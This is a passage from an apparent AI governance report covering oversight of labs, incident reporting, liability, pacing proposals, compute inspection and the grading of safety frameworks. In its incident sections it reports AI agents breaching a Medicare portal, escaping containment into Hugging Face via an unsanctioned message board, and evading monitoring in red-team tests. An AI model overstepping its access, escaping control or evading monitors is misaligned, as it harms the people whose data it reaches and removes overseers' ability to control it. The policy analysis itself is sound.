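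Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms of access. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from past runs, and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

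Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anybody else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits matter because an assessor often doesn't know what to ask for until an employee mentions it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other people.

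On conflicts of interest, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI reviews and approves the individuals who come, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality and conflicts. That is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, but a company could use this right to keep out its harshest critics. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its role looks like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

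If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it takes the dispute to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of the company's management, but every stage of the procedure is still inside OpenAI, and nobody outside can order the company to grant access to a file.

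The public has most to lose from limits on publication. OpenAI receives Transluce's report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, although OpenAI had not released the models that escaped containment in 2026. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot remove a finding from Apollo's report simply because it is unfavourable. Both groups may explain how redactions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

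METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the right works in practice. It gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was able to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silence. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of material that METR itself says had several plausible readings.

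A regulator could solve part of this problem. Rivals should not see Anthropic's research methods, but officials legally bound to confidentiality could read the complete report and check the conclusions against it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI board's committee. A law could require assessors to send the regulator the same version.

These arrangements can find problems despite their limits. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents earlier in 2026, and METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, but has since started to do so for its most capable models. Assessments of six weeks or four months are a start, but a model can change a great deal between them. GovAI recommends making such assessments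 continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating disputes.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is justified for a sandbox vulnerability that somebody could still exploit. But the delay needs a fixed end date, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report by continuing to make fixes.

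### Incident reports

The magazine Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government did not find out until September. On 4 September, the MP Chi Onwurah wrote to the UK's AI minister about the later Hugging Face breach and asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The committee's report two months later still listed mandatory reporting as missing.

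California does have a duty to report, but its definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

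Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. According to Onwurah's letter, the agents escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI might argue that the agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and a lawyer for the state might reply that the test was not designed to make them evade OpenAI. A reporting duty should not depend on who wins that argument, especially when the company itself makes the first judgement.

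The European Code's list is broader and its deadlines depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. They then send further reports until they have resolved the problem. New York's law allows 72 hours. A short deadline makes the first report worse, because the company won't yet know the cause, but it lets officials warn other developers while the warning is still useful.

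It is also unclear what incident reports achieve once the government has them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, where the public may be unable to see them. The office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. These may show that incidents are becoming more common, but another developer will need the technical details to check whether its own sandbox has the same flaw.

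Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a plan published in December 2026, would separate three activities. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, would work with governments to contain them, and would share vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs under legal protection. Aviation has had confidential reporting of near misses since the 1970s, and it works because pilots who admit a mistake usually learn more than they lose. AI companies have a stronger motive to stay quiet because a near miss can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, so the protection would have to cover trade secrets as well as blame.

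### The power to stop

Information is of limited use to a regulator who cannot act on it. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine, but no official can block a release. The UK can neither order restrictions, withdrawals or recalls nor seek a fine.

By mid-2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for more regulation of their own companies, in plans published within five weeks of each other. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They differ over how much power the government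 should have. Amodei wants a government agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release.

An airliner may not carry passengers until the aviation regulator has certified it, so it stays on the ground if officials fall behind. Under Europe's AI rules, a model may go on sale unless the Commission steps in, so any shortage of staff or evidence favours release. If AI models needed certification, the same shortages would delay release instead, and a badly run agency could hold up a harmless model for months.

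Microsoft also wants compulsory government testing, but only for the most advanced models, whose abilities may be new and whose risks are least understood. Legislation would give governments graduated powers in advance. They could first require more information, tests and monitoring, then set conditions on deployment, and if necessary restrict a developer's access to computing power. This looks more practical than a single power to ban, which officials might hesitate to use against a company with a hundred million customers.

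Powers over a model's release come too late for incidents during training and testing, and the Commons committee lists internal use, training and containment as a separate gap. Microsoft's proposals include tighter limits on autonomous AI research as it becomes more capable, and an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut down high-consequence systems. A regulator could order a test of the brake without understanding the model. Amodei later proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would also take effect before release.

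### Models that nobody can recall

The power to withdraw a model works when the model runs on the developer's computers, but not when its weights are open, because anyone can download, copy and run it. When OpenAI released open models, it explained that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that the company could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. If a regulator ordered a recall of such a model, law-abiding companies would stop using it, but others could keep their copies.

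So the checks have to happen before release, and they have to be stricter. A test of the model as published shows only how it behaves with its safety training intact. The developer also needs to retrain a copy as an attacker would and measure what that copy can do. For example, if the original refuses 95% of requests for help with a pathogen and the retrained copy refuses none, the regulator should base its decision on the copy's results.

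European law partly achieves this. The AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, but Kyrychenko and colleagues note that a model with systemic risk loses the exemption. Enforcement is harder because developers in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, make most of the advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to spread through the UK economy. A British regulator could forbid a hospital to use one, but could not stop the developer from publishing the weights or a criminal from downloading them.

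Strict rules would also hurt universities and small companies, which use open models because they can inspect and adapt them and nobody can cut off their access. A sensible law would leave most open models alone and focus on the few that add serious danger beyond what weaker models already in circulation pose.

### Who pays, and who may speak

Suppose a hospital's AI agent leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. The patient can sue the hospital. Under its contract with the developer, the hospital may be responsible for any errors, although it could not have retrained the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another British parliamentary report, says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers in this way. It argues that responsibility should rest with whoever is best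 able to prevent the harm. It also found that many regulators deal with parts of AI but no single body co-ordinates them, so some people who are harmed have no way to get redress.

The European Union has partly dealt with this. Under its revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A separate directive on AI liability would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. SB 53 creates no right to compensation for victims.

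Liability encourages care when harms are frequent enough for insurers to price and small enough for companies to pay. It works badly for catastrophes. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so its owners lose no more than they would from a disaster a tenth the size. The Commons committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would let the authorities act before anyone is harmed.

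Employees are often the first to know that a company is ignoring its own framework. SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents and report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. These protections would be most useful to employees who are afraid to speak, like the colleagues of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

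The protection has two weaknesses. It covers only certain kinds of catastrophic risk above a high threshold of harm, so an engineer has to judge whether a faulty monitor could contribute to more than 50 casualties before she knows whether the law protects her. LawAI also points out that outside evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation. A firm like Apollo could lose its access to OpenAI for telling the authorities what its staff saw there. European law is better here because it protects contractors as well as employees who report breaches of the AI Act.

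*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence to the UK Parliament on 13 October about leaving over safety concerns. Immediately afterwards, the committee put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. These employees had already resigned when they spoke, but whistleblower law should make it possible for employees to speak and keep their jobs.

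### The White House's voluntary commitments

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before there is a standard to audit against, and may at first have to use standards each company has written for itself.

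By mid-October the White House and several leading companies had also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a voluntary path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions unanswered. The Joint Commitment may be the same set of promises as the Accord under a different name, or it may fill in the Accord's details. Neither creates a legal duty, so a company could break its promise to the president to hire an auditor without breaking the law.

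Voluntary promises still have some effect. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement omitted Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge of employee-level access. A promise that a company can restate in weaker terms two months later is a poor substitute for a rule, but Altman's pledge did give critics something definite to compare with the result.

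### Expert staff and regulatory capture

These powers are useless unless regulators have people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. The Commons committee warns that the government needs the right skills to manage AI safety and must keep them up to date. California's reports go to an emergency management agency, which has more experience with disasters such as wildfires than with AI.

Most people with the skills regulators need work for AI companies or soon will. The Carnegie paper discloses that, since the work was done, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar also co-led the working group whose 2025 report, according to a California Senate press release, promoted the "trust, but verify" approach. In Britain, Onwurah objected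 that Matt Clifford was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. None of this shows that anybody gave dishonest advice, but a regulator that recruits from the industry should have waiting periods and publish its staff's interests.

Such moves are one route to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Another is for large companies to support rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A House of Lords committee warned of this in 2024. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that would benefit them. The three leaders' preference for one US-led body over a patchwork of state laws also deserves suspicion, because it could replace SB 53 with something weaker. Microsoft's wish for governments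 to build on the industry's existing practices deserves suspicion too, even though officials would still make the final decisions.

It is more useful to judge a rule by whether the regulator could use it to refuse something its sponsor wants than by the sponsor's motives. Amodei's proposed agency could block Anthropic's next model, and compulsory government testing could expose a fault in Microsoft's. The White House commitments do not meet this standard because they give no authority the power to refuse anything.

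Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. If a framework, tests and an audit cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold, but a quarter for a start-up earning $20 million. California uses the threshold to limit this burden, requiring less of developers with lower revenue. METR's (2025) template, based on the European Code, reduces the drafting work and covers everything from risk identification to the duties of staff.

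That exemption is flawed because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and have to give California only a short transparency report and notice of any critical incident. It would be better to base the paperwork on a company's size and the testing on what its model can do. A public body such as the AI Security Institute could then test a small developer's most dangerous models free of charge.

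## Limiting the pace of development

Even a regulator with full powers controls only the developers in its own country. A company that slows down to finish its safety work may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that does not, and a country that slows its companies may lose its lead to another country. A framework that binds only one company or one country cannot solve this problem.

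### Why each company prefers to race

Suppose two equally advanced companies each decide whether to slow down until their safeguards are ready or to race ahead. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

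If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to slow down does not help, because each company gains by breaking it. A rule with inspections can. Racing is worth one point more than slowing down in both columns, so a penalty changes the choice if:

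chance of being caught × penalty > 1

Inspectors have to catch more than half of the violations if the penalty is 2 points, but only slightly more than one in ten if it is 10 points.

The scores so far leave out the danger to the companies themselves. Suppose that whenever either company races, the risk of a disaster lowers both companies' scores by 2. A company that races alone now scores 2, which is less than the 3 it would get if both slowed down. But if its rival races, a company still prefers to race, since it scores −1 by racing and −2 by slowing down. Each company now wants to slow down if it can be sure the other will, so inspections might be enough without a penalty. An agreement therefore needs stronger enforcement among people who think the danger is small than among people who think it is large.

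Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because companies do sometimes hold back alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract the best recruits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages its rivals to race too.

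### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies could not proceed with models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

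The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites the gap between the two figures as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. During the 14 days, staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not for research to make later models more capable. The two kinds of work will be hard to separate, since a fix to the training software may help with both.

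Research continues during a wait because staff keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research 25% faster than the last, work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 48 days with the new one. A 60-day wait would therefore delay research by 12 days per generation, or 120 days over ten generations.

More detailed calculations give similar results. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Lifland gave median estimates for two earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

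| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that postponing one initial training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue. All these figures come from models of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", and a 60-day wait would provide that only if the estimates were badly wrong.

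Lifland's figures also depend on the wait applying to every improvement, however small, but Amodei's version covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by producing a series of models that are each 5% better than the last. Twelve such steps, none of which looks significant alone, compound to an 80% improvement.

Lifland supports the power to block training, although he expects disputes over how to use it. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which does not require officials to judge whether a model is safe. He and Amodei disagree most about a complete pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious,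 and negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

The two plans rest on different guesses about how long the safety work will take. If one more year is enough, the United States might be able to use most of its lead for safety work. Lifland thinks it will take many years, in which case slowing down in only one country cannot work.

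### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable.

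*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, which is the problem in the table. With shared limits, each company would know what its rivals have to do.

To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests several tests, including perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average probability it gave to the words that really came next, using the geometric average. If the model gave two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16:

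perplexity = 1 ÷ √(1/4 × 1/16) = 8

A perplexity of eight means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure it during training, so they could stop a run if perplexity fell below a set threshold. However, perplexity does not change when a model gets better tools or more time to reason, and companies can compare their scores only if they test on the same texts.

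OpenAI has not set the first threshold, explained what evidence would pass the monitoring check, or named anyone who could order a company to stop. In a short comment on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of limits that the companies can raise whenever they feel confident. But a strict monitoring check might stop even OpenAI's own next model, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

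An agreement among companies to slow development may also break antitrust law, because competitors would be jointly holding back their products. Even if all the companies were willing, they would probably need a government's permission.

### Not building AGI, or building it only with a licence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, rejects the assumption that somebody has to build AGI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he describes dangerous systems as those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that tools lacking at least one of the three could provide most of the benefits. AlphaFold, for example, is neither general nor autonomous.

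His main proposal is a legal cap on computation. He suggested 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it. He would also impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three properties, so they would have to pay for harm even if no one proved they were careless. Safer designs would face lighter rules, giving companies a financial reason to build tools instead.

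The cap matters more than the liability because no company could pay for the worst disasters. But like any compute threshold, the cap would have to come down as training methods improved. Aguirre also wrote his plan before AI agents could do a full day of a skilled programmer's work. A government adopting his plan now would have to decide whether to withdraw systems that millions of people already use.

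Licensing would allow a developer to train AGI, but only after proving that it would be safe. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could block a training run. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models.

A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so an agency might license a training run in stages. It could approve the first tenth of the computation based on a forecast of the model's abilities, test the partly trained model, and approve the next stage only if the forecast was accurate. This would catch surprises early, as long as the abilities grew gradually.

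A licensing agency would have difficulty deciding what to accept as proof of safety. If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a compelling safety case for a dangerous model, an agency that required one would refuse every application, and licensing would have much the same effect as Aguirre's ban.

### The case against limits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, opposes these plans. He told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", and he holds AI developers responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his argument that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

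Sacks is right that Anthropic could begin a 60-day wait tomorrow. The payoff table shows why it might refuse to wait alone and still sincerely want a law that binds everyone.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger when it concerns the details of a rule. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would impose compliance costs on more and more start-ups, though lawmakers could avoid this by raising it regularly. Sacks accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. The waiting period is also an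 odd way to protect a leader, because the company with the newest model has the most to lose from leaving it idle.

Some critics who favor regulation distrust Amodei as much as Sacks does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He treats Amodei's stake in the outcome as a reason for public control, whereas Sacks uses the same suspicion of Amodei to argue against regulation.

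Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different kind of objection in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. A hospital, for instance, takes years to reorganise its work around a new system, however capable the system is at release. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it does very well, and its performance on open-ended ones. They therefore want to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

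Resilience has a practical advantage over any limit on the pace of development, because a country can repair its software and strengthen its hospitals without its rivals' cooperation. Resilience also helps if the limits fail. But the argument about slow adoption is weaker for systems that can cause harm before anybody adopts them. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in an internal test. A slower pace would support resilience by giving institutions time to reform.

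### Governments acting together

The same table applies between countries, but no court can enforce a penalty. Amodei's September essay called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping American controls on exports of advanced chips. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It may be hard to persuade China to coordinate on safety while the controls remain. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) describe export controls as part of a zero-sum approach that makes countries less willing to cooperate. They want a system centred on the United Nations, and note that China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

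In July 2026, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set AI standards, assess risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to the best models would be the reward for slowing down. This would attract countries that have no such models, but it would give China little that it could not build within a year.

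The Millennium Project tried to find out what experts from many countries would accept. It first asked 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia for their views on 22 questions. It used their answers to draw up a list of possible rules and five models of global governance. A larger panel of futurists, diplomats, lawyers, scientists and others, from more than 40 countries, then rated the rules and models in a "Real-Time Delphi", an online survey in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can change their own answers until the survey closes.

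One rule on the list would make developers prove safety in an audit before they received a licence. The five models were:

- a UN agency for AGI that shares some duties with existing bodies such as the World Trade Organization;
- a UN agency with one division for AGI and another for all other AI;
- a body of governments, companies and other groups that uses narrow AI systems to help with its work;
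- a few computing centres, under international supervision, that hold all the most powerful chips and give member countries equal access;
- no central body, with AGI emerging from many developers and belonging to nobody.

Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, later chaired a panel for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. In 2025 that panel recommended a UN convention on AGI and a study of whether a UN agency was feasible. A Delphi study can show which ideas experts find attractive, but its participants do not have to carry those ideas out, for example by giving up computer chips. They can also move towards one another's answers simply because they see them.

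An international AI governance organisation would need some way to make countries comply. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and enforcement met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Losing these markets and supplies would be the penalty for not complying. The penalty would be severe for a small country, but much milder for one that makes its own chips and has a huge home market.

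Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a softer agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The G20 is a good place to start because it includes both the United States and China. But its declarations are not legally binding, and each government would decide for itself whether it was keeping a general promise of human control. The sections on disclosure and independent checks matter more, because other countries could see whether a government was carrying them out.

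### What inspectors could count

Supporters of international limits often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They can check this because a bomb needs a physical material that is hard to make. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can weigh the uranium, measure how enriched it is, seal the containers and compare the total with the country's records.

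Computer chips are the nearest equivalent. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and in practice might average 40% of that. To finish the run in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer would need:

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 290,000 chips

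These chips, with cooling and other equipment, would use about 400 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station produces. A site that large is visible in satellite images, and its electricity supply is hard to hide. Only a few companies make such chips, so inspectors could also compare sales records with the number of chips they find.

Chips are harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can test a sample of uranium to learn whether it is suitable for a reactor or a bomb, but they can't tell by looking at a room full of chips whether the chips are answering customers or training a forbidden model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a hash of the weights of the model they are working on. The developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the results matched the hashes. This would require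 changes to the chips' built-in software and some trust in the machines that repeat the training.

Other rules are harder to inspect from outside:

| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Cap on computation | How many chips a developer has, and how long it uses them for training |
| Waiting period | Which model helped with which piece of research |
| OpenAI's shared limits | How capable a model is, and whether people can follow what it does |
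| Ban on AGI | That nobody is building it anywhere, including by methods that need few chips |

Embedded assessors with access to a company's records could probably check whether it had observed a waiting period. But China and the United States seem unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the records of their best AI laboratories. An agreement between the two would therefore have to begin with chips and electricity, even though Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's thresholds address the danger more directly.

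This kind of inspection would not work on finished models, because a developer can hand over a model's weights and keep a copy on a few disks, whereas a country that gives up uranium no longer has it. Inspectors would have to catch a forbidden training run before it ended. If they visited every 30 days, they would find a 100-day run less than a third of the way through. If better methods cut the run to ten days, two out of three such runs would start and finish between visits.

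## How published frameworks have been assessed

Most outsiders can read a company's safety framework but see very little of what the company does. Several groups have graded the frameworks anyway, and because legislators now rely on the frameworks, it matters what the grades measure.

Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. Anyone can confirm that the framework makes this promise by reading it. Judging whether the promise is adequate requires knowing whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, which takes expertise and probably access to the tests. Checking whether the company keeps the promise requires seeing the records for every release.

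Outsiders can occasionally see that a developer has broken a commitment in its framework. xAI, the developer of Grok, said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version a month later, so someone reading only that version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

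### An early grading rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to assess promises, adequacy and conduct together. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, had published a framework. Under their rubric, graders give each framework a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") on seven criteria, guided by 21 more specific questions.

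| What graders judge | Criteria | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | Does the framework include safety margins? |
| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Can the product team interfere with the people who carry it out? |
| Assurance: can outsiders tell? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Do third parties audit how the company carries it out? |

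The grades could come from a survey of experts, a Delphi study or an audit. Only auditors would see confidential records and interview staff, so surveys and Delphi studies can reveal little about adherence. Alaga and colleagues illustrated the rubric with five invented frameworks and did not grade any real ones.

They also warn against averaging the letter grades. If an A is worth 5 points and an F nothing, a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for everything else would average 3.6, between a B and a C, though it would not deserve praise. They suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead, so that a zero for any one makes the total zero. Their formula also weights each category, but the weights don't affect the ranking, because doubling one doubles every company's total.

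### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored only what companies had promised. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A company gets 0% if it does not mention a practice, 25% if it deals with it partially, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations.

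| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
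| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
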